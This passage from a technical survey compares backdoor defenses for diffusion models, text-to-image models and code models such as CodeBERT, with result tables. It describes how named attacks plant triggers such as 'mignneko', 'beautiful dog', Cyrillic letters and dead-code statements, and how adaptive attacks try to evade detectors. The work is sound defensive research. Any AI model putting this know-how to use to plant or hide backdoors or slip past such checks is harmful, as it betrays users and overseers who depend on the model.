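The first term trains the model to respond to triggered noise as it would to the same noise without the trigger. The second preserves its response to ordinary noise. Without the frozen copy, the model could also satisfy the first term by responding to ordinary noise as if it contained the trigger.

L_train is the usual diffusion loss on clean images. When An and colleagues left it out, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found another trigger that still produced the target. For the clean images, they used either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model, and the two worked equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the real data left the ASR close to 100%.

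The evaluation of Elijah covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, with 13 samplers and all three attacks. The models were DDPMs, which denoise the image itself; NCSNs, an older design; and latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image. An attack counted as successful if the generated picture was close enough to the target. The table also shows the change in FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

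| Attack | Model and training images | Detection accuracy | Change in ASR after removal | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ faces | 100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −100% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −96% | +17% |
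| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion | 11 fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | +17% |

FID rose by 3% on average. Detection with a threshold was almost as accurate as with the random forest, at 92% to 100%. But each test included only about 30 clean models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often Elijah would raise false alarms on a large collection of published models.

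An and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the backdoor training. In the other, the attacker trained step T normally and began the shift one step later, because Elijah examines only step T. Neither produced a working backdoor. At least with these methods, an attacker has to create the shift that Elijah relies on.

### TERD

Elijah assumes that the noise prediction contains half of the trigger and that all triggered images look alike. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions.

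Their search applies the same candidate trigger r to two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, to make inputs x₁ and x₂. It then minimizes

‖[M(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [M(x₂, t) − ε₂]‖ − λ·‖r‖.

In a backdoored model, subtracting the noise from each prediction leaves the part contributed by the trigger. This part is the same for both samples, so it cancels out whatever its size. In the one-pixel example, noise of −0.3 and 0.4 would give predictions of 0.2 and 0.9, leaving 0.5 in both cases. The last term, with a small weight λ, favors larger triggers, which keeps the search away from a trigger of zero.

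The simplified clean model would pass this test too, because both of its remainders are 1. The method therefore relies on real clean networks responding less neatly to shifted noise than the simplified model does. Mo and colleagues report that the search on clean models ends close to zero.

The search begins with the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target picture hardly affects the input and random noise can take its place. In the second stage, it generates a picture from the candidate trigger in ten quick steps and uses that picture as an estimate of the target.

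TERD tests the recovered trigger instead of the images it produces. For each pixel, it calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the triggered noise distribution is from the ordinary one. If the trigger only shifts the mean by r, the divergence is r²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a high average divergence, while a patch gives very uneven values. TERD flags a model if either the average or the variance is more than three standard deviations above the mean for clean models. This test can work even if the backdoor has several target images.

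The recovered trigger also lets a service check each noise input. TERD rejects an input that is more probable under the triggered distribution than under the ordinary one. When the two distributions have the same spread, this means rejecting inputs that are closer to r than to 0.

Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean and 120 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, and TERD classified all of them correctly. By their definitions, Elijah missed 48% of the BadDiffusion models. In the TrojDiff test, it flagged every model, including the clean ones. In the VillanDiffusion test, it found 62% of the backdoored models but cleared only 3% of the clean ones. These results are far worse than those in the Elijah paper. One reason may be that Elijah's detector seems to have been trained on just 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones from a single BadDiffusion setting.

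TERD took between 11 and 24 minutes to recover a trigger on one Nvidia A100, compared with at least 29 hours to train the model. An attacker can try to evade TERD by using a fainter trigger. When Mo and colleagues reduced the TrojDiff trigger to a tenth of its strength, detection got worse, but so did the model's ordinary images, because noise with the trigger had become hard to distinguish from noise without it.

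### Diff-Cleanse

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, don't assume anything about how the trigger appears in the noise predictions. They search for a pattern that makes the finished images less diverse, by minimizing

1 − average of cos(E(xᵢ), E(xⱼ)),

where E is a pretrained image encoder and xᵢ and xⱼ are images generated with the candidate trigger.

Clean models also have patterns that reduce diversity, but these tend to produce plain black images or noise. Diff-Cleanse therefore adds a penalty for images whose entropy is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, detection accuracy was only 51% to 75%. The method flags a model if at least half of the generated images belong to one group of similar images. The cut-offs are fixed, so the defender doesn't need a collection of clean or backdoored models for comparison.

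Comparing embeddings also helps when the target is a class of images. TrojDiff can make a model produce different pictures of horses, which differ pixel by pixel but have similar embeddings. Diff-Cleanse detected all TrojDiff backdoors of this kind, and its recovered triggers produced the target class 71% to 73% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The table compares their trigger search with Elijah's on some of these models. ASR is measured using the recovered trigger, so a higher figure means a better recovery.

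| Attack and model | Elijah, detection accuracy | Elijah, ASR of trigger | Diff-Cleanse, detection accuracy | Diff-Cleanse, ASR of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| TrojDiff, one target image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
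| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth row, Elijah detected every backdoor even though the triggers it recovered never produced the target image. The images they did produce must have differed from those of clean models in some other way. In such cases, the defender has no target image to inspect, and Elijah's removal step would train the model to ignore the wrong pattern.

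Diff-Cleanse removes the backdoor by pruning. It estimates how important each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature map) is for ordinary generation and for triggered generation. It then deletes the 1% to 2% of channels whose importance differs most between the two and fine-tunes the model on clean or generated images, using the unpruned model as a guide.

This reduced the ASR by between 0.78 and 1.00, and the reduction was smallest for TrojDiff with a fast sampler on faces. FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1, apparently in points rather than percent, so the figures aren't comparable with Elijah's. An existing pruning method that doesn't use the trigger had to delete 7% to 13% of the channels to achieve the same effect, and FID rose by 4.4 to 8.5. Pruning still worked when the recovered trigger activated the backdoor only weakly, so Diff-Cleanse depends less on a good recovery than one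 might expect.

### PureDiffusion

Elijah uses only one of the denoising steps. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, calculated how strongly the trigger should appear in the prediction at every step of BadDiffusion:

λₜ = √(1 − aₜ) / (1 + √bₜ).

In their experiments, b_T is 0.98 and a_T is almost 0, so λ is 0.50 at step T and Elijah's value was right for this attack. Mo and colleagues' formula for BadDiffusion also gives 0.50 with these settings, although they describe Elijah's value as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. λ falls to about 0.005 by the end of denoising, so most of the evidence is in the early denoising steps.

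The formula doesn't include the trigger, so the defender can calculate λₜ before starting the search. PureDiffusion then looks for one trigger that fits the first ten steps. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, which makes the calculation longer but provides more evidence for the search.

The original paper tests ten trigger-target combinations on CIFAR-10, all with BadDiffusion. Five appear here, with the ASR of the attacker's own trigger for comparison.

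| Trigger and target | Attacker's trigger | Elijah's trigger | PureDiffusion's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, cat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree, cat | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Small stop sign, hat | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Warning sign, hat | 87.5% | 18.75% | 87.5% |
| Large stop sign, hat | 75% | 0% | 68.75% |

Elijah recovered the house but failed completely on the large stop sign. Truong and Le don't know why some triggers are harder to recover than others. The percentages are all multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from only 16 images, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

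*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) extends the search to TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion and covers the first 50 steps. A second stage refines the trigger by comparing two noise samples, much as TERD does.

The extension also adds a second detection test, and the defender flags the model if either test does. The first test generates images with and without the recovered trigger, and flags the model if the images generated without it are, on average, at least five times as far apart as those generated with it. An attacker can defeat this test by using several target pictures. The second test is TERD's check of the trigger itself, which is weak against triggers that resemble ordinary noise.

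With three target pictures, the first test alone was 66.1% accurate, the second 97.7% and the combination 98.3%. With triggers made to resemble noise, the figures were 97.1%, 46.7% and 97.8%. In the three-target experiment, the combination reportedly cleared 98.9% of clean models, compared with 93.2% for the first test. Those two figures are inconsistent with a rule that flags a model whenever either test does, because such a rule can't clear more clean models than either test alone.

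The 2025 paper also compares detection accuracy on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The simple triggers are the defaults from the attack papers, such as a gray box, while the difficult ones include warning signs and a large stop sign.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | Extended PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Simple | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
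| TrojDiff | Simple | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Simple | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

TERD's perfect results seem to depend on easy triggers. On difficult VillanDiffusion triggers, it found only 5.8% of the backdoored models, and even the extended PureDiffusion missed about a quarter.

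Recovering a trigger can also help attackers. Truong and Le found that their recovered triggers sometimes worked better than the originals, and showed that an attacker could use the same kind of search to raise the attack success rate to nearly 100% with much less backdoor training.

### Conflicting results for Elijah

Elijah's reported performance varies between papers, even on standard attacks. For VillanDiffusion, An and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 100%, Jiang and colleagues between 50% and 100%, and Truong and Le about 28%. For TrojDiff with one target image, Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah made no errors, while Mo and colleagues found that it flagged every clean model as backdoored.

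Poor trigger recovery can't fully explain the lowest figures. Two-thirds of the models in Truong and Le's 2025 comparison had backdoors, so a detector that flagged everything would have been 67% accurate. An accuracy of 28% suggests that the cut-offs were also wrong for those models. Elijah learns its cut-offs from other models, and they may not work on models trained by others. The developers of competing defenses ran all the unfavorable tests and may have spent less effort adjusting Elijah than their own methods.

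The evidence that Elijah struggles with complex triggers is stronger, because it depends on whether a recovered trigger produces the attacker's picture, not on a cut-off. The triggers Elijah recovered often failed to produce that picture in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and in both papers by Truong and Le.

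## T2IShield: detecting trigger words in text-to-image models

An attacker who hides a trigger in the starting noise has to control that noise, but in a text-to-image model the attacker can put the trigger in the prompt, which every user controls. The noise then looks normal, so checking it doesn't reveal the trigger. Searching for the trigger is also hard, because it could be any word, character or phrase. Most defenses therefore check each prompt as the model processes it. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first method for detecting triggered prompts in these models.

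Stable Diffusion, the public model family that appears in nearly all the tests below, has two main parts. A text encoder, often CLIP's, splits the prompt into tokens and converts them into embeddings. A denoising network then turns random noise into an image in about 50 steps. At every step, the network's cross-attention layers compare each region of the unfinished image with each token:

M = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d).

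Q contains a vector for each image region, K contains a vector calculated from each token's embedding, and d is the length of each vector. For each region, the softmax gives every token a share, and these shares add up to 1. A token's shares across all regions form its cross-attention map. If the prompt is "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" is normally strongest where the dog appears.

### Where the backdoor sits and what it changes

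An attacker can put a backdoor in the text encoder, the cross-attention weights or the rest of the denoising network. They can also put it in a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that people share to teach a public model a new style or subject. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a detector should work wherever the attacker put the backdoor.

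| Attack | Part changed | Example of a trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | A Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter | The model follows the attacker's prompt instead |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | "beautiful dog" | A zebra replaces the dog |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | An invisible character, or "I like this photo." | A fixed patch appears in the image |
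| VillanDiffusion, prompt version | LoRA | "mignneko" | A fixed picture of a hacker replaces the image |
| Personalization backdoor | Model fine-tuned on a few pictures | "<dog-toy>" | A particular toy replaces the dog |

Rickrolling trains the text encoder to give a triggered prompt nearly the same embedding as a prompt the attacker wrote, so the attack doesn't need to change the denoising network. EvilEdit changes a few cross-attention weights directly, without training, so that the network treats "beautiful dog" as "zebra".

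A service could block some of these triggers by replacing unusual characters with ordinary ones. That wouldn't help against "latte", another VillanDiffusion trigger, which an innocent user might type.

The last column of the table matters more for detection than the second. Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion replace the whole image, while the other three attacks change one object or add a patch, and the prompt still determines the rest of the image.

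### Two tests on the attention maps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the cross-attention maps of clean and triggered prompts. Each word in a clean prompt had its own pattern, but in a triggered prompt the maps of the other words came to resemble the trigger's. They call this the assimilation phenomenon. It plausibly occurs because the model can produce the attacker's picture only by suppressing what the other words describe.

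T2IShield averages each token's map over all 50 steps and then measures how much the maps differ. Its simpler test calculates their spread,

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖,

where L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map of the i-th token and M̄ is the average map. Suppose an image has two regions and the prompt has two words. If the words' maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and F is 0.42. If the maps are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), F is only 0.07. Real maps have many more regions, and T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5.

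F shows how much the maps differ but not in what way. The other test therefore uses their covariance, which records how the maps vary together. It compresses each map to 20 numbers, Sᵢ, and calculates

C = 1/(L − 1) · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ.

The result is a 20-by-20 table, whatever the length of the prompt. T2IShield takes the matrix logarithm of C, which makes it suitable for linear methods, and passes it to a linear classifier. The defender has to train the classifier on both clean and triggered prompts.

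Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on different triggers with different targets, using 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts each time. Precision (P) is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, recall (R) is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

| Attack | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Spread | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
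| Rickrolling | Covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Spread | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The average F1 is 86.5% for the spread test and 88.9% for the covariance test. The covariance test is much better on VillanDiffusion, where the maps share a structure but differ in strength, and somewhat worse on Rickrolling.

The spread test raised many false alarms despite its F1 of 78%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, its precision of 66.1% and recall of 95.8% mean that it flagged about 49% of the clean prompts. The covariance test flagged about 23%. A public service couldn't reject that many ordinary requests.

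The covariance test also depends on which attacks the defender has seen. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained it only on VillanDiffusion, its F1 on Rickrolling fell to 79.7%. Training it only on Rickrolling gave an F1 of 79.0% on VillanDiffusion.

### Finding and erasing the trigger word

T2IShield next looks for the trigger in each flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from one half, and uses CLIP to compare that image with the original. If the similarity is above 0.85, it keeps that half. Otherwise it tries the other half. It repeats this until one token is left.

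For example, suppose "latte" is the trigger in "a brown dog sleeping near a latte mug". The first four words produce a dog, while the last four produce the attacker's picture. The search then rejects "near a", keeps "latte mug", and narrows that to "latte". If neither half reproduces the original image, T2IShield clears the prompt as a false alarm.

This search had an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate an image on the same graphics card. The search could miss a trigger made of several words. If the split separates "beautiful" from "dog", neither half contains the complete trigger, and T2IShield may classify the prompt as clean.

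T2IShield erases the trigger with concept editing, which developers normally use to remove an artist's style or an unwanted object from a model. The edit gives the trigger the same representation as an empty prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried two existing editors, ReFACT and UCE, on 16 triggers. ReFACT changes the text encoder, and UCE changes the cross-attention layers.

| Model | ASR | Similarity to the images for the same prompts without the trigger |
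|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97% | 0.52 |
| After UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
| After ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 |

With UCE, the attack success rate was zero for ten triggers but 100% for three others. Even when UCE stopped the attacker's image from appearing, the new image often didn't match the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that meaningless tokens are harder to isolate in cross-attention than in the text encoder.

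ReFACT's 1% applies to triggers that the defender has correctly identified. T2IShield can erase a trigger only after someone has used it, and only if both detection and localization succeed.

### Backdoors that change only part of the image

T2IShield relies on the trigger dominating the image. BadT2I's trigger only has to produce a patch in one corner, so "dog" and "beach" can keep their usual attention maps. EvilEdit replaces the dog with a zebra but can leave the beach unchanged. The halving search has the same problem, because the half of the prompt containing the trigger may produce the same patch in an otherwise different picture.

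*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by masking one ordinary word in a triggered prompt. The model's internal activity hardly changed with the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks, so the trigger was in control, as assumed. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, the activity changed noticeably.

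One response, *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), measures how each word in the prompt affects the words for objects in cross-attention, instead of how it affects the whole picture. Other researchers have moved away from attention maps or combined them with other measurements.

### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

NaviT2I, the detector by Zhai, Li and colleagues, looks for a word with an unusually large effect on the model. It masks each word in turn, skipping common ones such as "the", and runs the first denoising step on the original prompt c and the masked version c′. The effect of the missing word is

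δ(c, c′) = Σ over layers of (1/n) · ‖A(c) − A(c′)‖₁,

where A contains a layer's activations and n is how many there are. (In convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages the activations over the image.) If masking most words gives a δ of around 1 and masking "mignneko" gives 3, that word is probably a trigger. The rest of the picture can still depend on the other words.

The first step is enough for many backdoors because the prompt has most of its influence early. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the prompt's effect on the predicted noise shrinks exponentially as the image becomes less noisy. When they switched prompts partway through generation, the final image followed the earlier prompt, including its trigger or lack of one, even when the later prompt was used for more steps. Checking a prompt takes 7% to 14% of the time it takes to generate an image, and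 longer prompts take more time because they have more words to mask.

### Backdoor Sentinel: consistency of the predicted noise

NaviT2I needs the model's internal activations, which a company may refuse to show an outside auditor. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that requires the company to share only the noise that the model predicts at each step. For a clean prompt, this prediction should change smoothly from one step to the next. They found sudden jumps when a trigger pulled the image toward the attacker's target.

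The detector calculates the average squared difference between neighboring predictions and compares it with a limit for that step,

τₜ = μₜ + kₜ·σₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts. It flags the prompt if any step exceeds its limit. The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. If σₜ ranges from 1 to 5, a step with a σₜ of 3 gets a multiplier of 4.25. A fixed multiplier of 3 caused too many false alarms, since a clean prompt has to pass the test at every step.

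The detector checks only the first 60% of generation steps, so an attacker might try to activate the backdoor later. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained BadT2I only on the last 40% of steps, the attack never worked, because those steps mainly add fine detail. They also trained a backdoor with a penalty for sudden changes in the predicted noise. This made detection harder but seriously damaged the model's images, with or without the trigger.

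The auditor needs to know the company's settings. Accuracy fell sharply when the clean baseline used a different guidance value, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Keeping a separate baseline for each value solved this.

### NDDL: learning normal denoising

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a small network to predict how a clean generation will continue. Their method, NDDL, summarizes each step with a list of numbers r that describes the cross-attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise. The network sees only clean prompts during training and learns to predict the next list, r̂. The error at each step is

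E = (1/d) · ‖r − r̂‖²,

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of about five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over all the steps would dilute a brief disturbance.

Combining attention, the unfinished image and noise raised accuracy on BadT2I to 99.0%, compared with 63.5% for attention alone, 59.5% for the unfinished image alone and 58.7% for noise alone. The middle of generation was the most informative part and the beginning the least, although NaviT2I relies entirely on the first step. Both findings could be right, because the two methods measure different things.

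To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks how far the score falls. It recovered the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a sentence trigger, compared with 86.8% and 73.8% for T2IShield. Triggers defined by meaning instead of fixed words would probably be harder for all these detectors to find, since no particular word has to stand out. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes increasingly concealed attacks as a growing challenge for methods that check individual prompts.

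### Conflicting test results

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared their detector with three others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of these, UFID, needs only finished images. It generates several variations for a prompt and checks whether they are unusually similar. The table gives detection accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | Trigger changes | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
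|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Personalization backdoor | Object | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

These results fit the argument about partial changes well. T2IShield and UFID did best on VillanDiffusion and performed close to chance on most of the other attacks. NaviT2I missed the personalization backdoor, apparently because its trigger has little effect in the early steps.

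The EvilEdit figures may understate how well the detectors work. In the repair tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues, this backdoor succeeded on only 46.8% of triggered prompts. If it succeeded equally often in the detection tests, a detector that flagged exactly the prompts where the attack succeeded would have been 73.4% accurate, almost the same as Backdoor Sentinel.

Li, Liu and colleagues report much higher figures for the older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in a LoRA, and STEBA is a recent attack designed to use less computation.

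| Attack | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 84.8% | 71.5% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 85.3% | 62.5% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 81.3% | 68.1% | 91.3% | 98.2% |
| Rickrolling | 85.5% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 73.3% | 52.7% | 79.8% | 96.8% |

T2IShield's accuracy on BadT2I is about 50% in one set of tests and 85% in the other. Wang, Gu and colleagues got similar results for NaviT2I on model versions 1.4 and 1.5, so the model version probably doesn't explain the difference. The two sets of tests also used different prompt collections and different EvilEdit triggers ("beautiful dog" and "beautiful cat"). A stronger EvilEdit backdoor could explain part of the gap for that attack, but not the gap for BadT2I, which already had an attack success rate of 100%.

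The lower figures for T2IShield seem more believable. Zhai and colleagues also found that it works only against some backdoors, and they explain why it should miss BadT2I and EvilEdit. The second table shows no advantage for T2IShield or UFID on Rickrolling, which replaces the whole image and should suit them best. NDDL may still be the best of these detectors, but nobody has compared it directly with Backdoor Sentinel, and accuracies from the two tables aren't comparable.

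Backdoor Sentinel, NaviT2I and NDDL all did worse on Stable Diffusion 3 models, which have a different kind of denoising network. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy on BadT2I fell to between 77% and 85%, and NaviT2I's fell to 51%. On version 3.5, NDDL detected Rickrolling with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 98.2% on version 1.5.

### Access and cost

The last column of this table gives the number of denoising steps, and generating one image takes 50. The counts for the first four methods come from Wang, Gu and colleagues.

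| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Steps for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Triggered examples to set up its tests | 50 |
| UFID | Finished images | Several images for each prompt | 200 |
| NaviT2I | Internal activations | Some clean prompts | 7 |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Predicted noise | 500 clean prompts | About 8 |
| NDDL | Attention maps, unfinished images and predicted noise | Clean prompts and a small trained network | About 30, if it checks the middle of generation |

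T2IShield's own calculation takes only hundredths of a second, so it adds almost no time if the service is going to generate the image anyway. However, it can't stop a bad request early. Backdoor Sentinel's figure of 8 steps probably applies to triggered prompts, because a clean prompt has to pass every check in the first 30 steps. Checking a clean prompt also adds little time, since the service needs those steps to make the image.

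### Removing the backdoor

A service that can't change its model could alter the prompts instead. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a defense by Chew and colleagues that changes characters and words in the prompt. The defense was good at disabling triggers but poor at identifying the prompts that contained them.

Wang, Gu and colleagues summarize two removal methods from 2025 that require the defender to know the trigger already. Spatial attention unlearning, by Jha, Aravindan and colleagues, compares the model's attention patterns for prompts with and without the trigger, and uses the difference to make the model unlearn the trigger. *Sealing the Backdoor*, by the same team, uses distillation guided by cross-attention. The teacher is the backdoored model given a clean prompt, and the student is the model given the prompt with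 the trigger added. Training makes the student match the teacher's predicted noise and cross-attention maps. Elijah's removal step also uses the backdoored model's normal behavior as the standard to copy, but here the student also learns from the maps which words should influence which parts of the image.

Wang, Gu and colleagues object that making a model forget a trigger can also erase an ordinary concept. If the model has learned to turn "dog" into "zebra", breaking that link may leave it unable to draw a dog. This is a serious problem for UCE, which replaces "beautiful dog" with an empty prompt. Distillation might avoid the problem if the teacher's clean prompt still mentions a dog and the model still draws one correctly.

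Their own repair doesn't need to know which word is the trigger. It starts with one flagged prompt and asks a language model to write 100 longer versions that contain the original text unchanged. Both the suspect model and a clean reference model then generate an image for each. After adding noise ε to these images, the defender trains the suspect model to minimize

‖M(x_ref) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(M(x_ref), M(x_bad)),

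where M is the suspect model's noise prediction, x_ref is the noisy reference image and x_bad is the noisy image from the suspect model. The first term teaches the model to denoise a normal picture when the prompt contains the trigger. The second pushes its predictions for normal and attacked pictures apart. The defender trains only on the part of generation where the detector found anomalies, which takes about three minutes.

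Wang, Gu and colleagues compared this repair with the two editors from T2IShield but not with the two methods that require a known trigger. Each cell shows the ASR, with the FID for ordinary prompts in parentheses. A lower FID means the images are closer to those of a clean model.

| Attack | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% (39.3) | 0.5% (39.4) | 0.8% (128.5) | 0% (43.5) |
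| BadT2I, sentence | 100% (41.2) | 74.5% (41.2) | 0.1% (46.7) | 0% (46.6) |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% (36.3) | 37.3% (36.8) | 0.6% (112.4) | 4.0% (44.4) |
| Personalization backdoor | 92.9% (54.8) | 81.7% (54.8) | 91.4% (73.3) | 2.0% (35.1) |

ReFACT did very well on a one-token trigger, as it had in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, but mostly failed on longer ones. UCE often removed the backdoor but ruined ordinary images in the process. Backdoor Sentinel's repair kept the ASR at 4% or less throughout.

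Average FID was slightly better after the repair, but only because it improved for the personalization backdoor. For the other three attacks it worsened, rising by 4 to 8 points. The improvement may partly be an artifact of the test, since the repair trains on images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 model and FID also measures similarity to a clean model's images.

Limiting the training to the suspicious steps helped. With the same 50 updates spread over all steps, the ASR on the sentence version of BadT2I was still 41.8%. It took 200 updates to bring it down to 0.3%, and by then the FID had risen to 50.6.

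The repair requires a reference model that responds normally to the flagged prompt. The reference can be an older model, and Wang, Gu and colleagues repaired the larger SDXL using Stable Diffusion 1.4. But if both models came from the same poisoned source, they might both respond to the trigger, and the defender would have to notice this by looking at the reference model's images.

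## CodePurify: removing triggers from the input of code-understanding models

Unlike image generators, many code models output labels. A defect detector labels a function as defective or safe, and a clone detector predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. A code-search model instead ranks snippets by how well they match a plain-English query. To attack one, the attacker picks a target word, such as "file", and snippets with the trigger rise in the ranking whenever a query contains that word. Most of the tests below use CodeBERT, CodeT5 or UniXcoder, which are fairly small public models that researchers fine-tune for each task.

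An attacker might want a defect detector to label vulnerable code as safe. There are three main kinds of trigger:

- Dead code is a statement that never runs or has no effect, such as `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`. A fixed trigger is the same statement every time, while a grammar trigger is a new one generated from a template.
- A renamed identifier is a variable or function with an unusual name, such as one with "rb" added. AFRAIDOOR, the attack from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, chooses different names for each program.
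- A meaning-preserving rewrite is a rare way of writing something ordinary, such as `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`.

None of these changes what the program does, so running it won't reveal the trigger.

### Why having labels doesn't solve the problem

The outlier test in Neural Cleanse can't work on a defect detector because the detector has only two labels. Searching for a trigger for each label is manageable, but the two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median, so both get an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however different the sizes are.

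The search is also harder because code tokens are discrete, so they cannot be changed gradually the way Neural Cleanse changes pixels. CodeBERT's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token triggers.

Purifying code is difficult for a similar reason. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CodePurify* that a defender can add noise to an image and let a generative model restore it, but random changes to a program disrupt its syntax and meaning. A trigger can also look like ordinary code, since developers sometimes write dead code themselves.

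### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Researchers often test code backdoors against activation clustering and another defense from image classification, spectral signatures. For spectral signatures, the defender takes the model's internal representation R(x) of each training example and finds the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each example's score is

((R(x) − R̄)·v)²,

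where R̄ is the average representation. If the poison shifts the representations, poisoned examples should have the highest scores, and the defender deletes them.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that the image version of the method did not work well on triggers that change a program's structure. It was also unclear which part of a code model to use as the representation. The paper's adapted version detected dead-code triggers well, though on simple models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) questions whether later researchers have used good settings. It also points out that they often judge the method by proxy measures, which take less computation than retraining the model and measuring the ASR but may not predict the ASR.

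Mu and colleagues retrained the models. On clone detection, spectral signatures left the attack success rate at 100% in all 16 tests. Activation clustering lowered it in only three tests, all with 5% of the data poisoned instead of 1%.

### CodePurify on a short function

CodePurify checks each piece of code before the model classifies it. The defender needs the model's confidence in its answers but not its weights or training data. Suppose a user submits this C function, which copies n bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking the size:

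```
int load(char *src, int n) {
    if (1 < 0) return 7;
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    return n;
}
```

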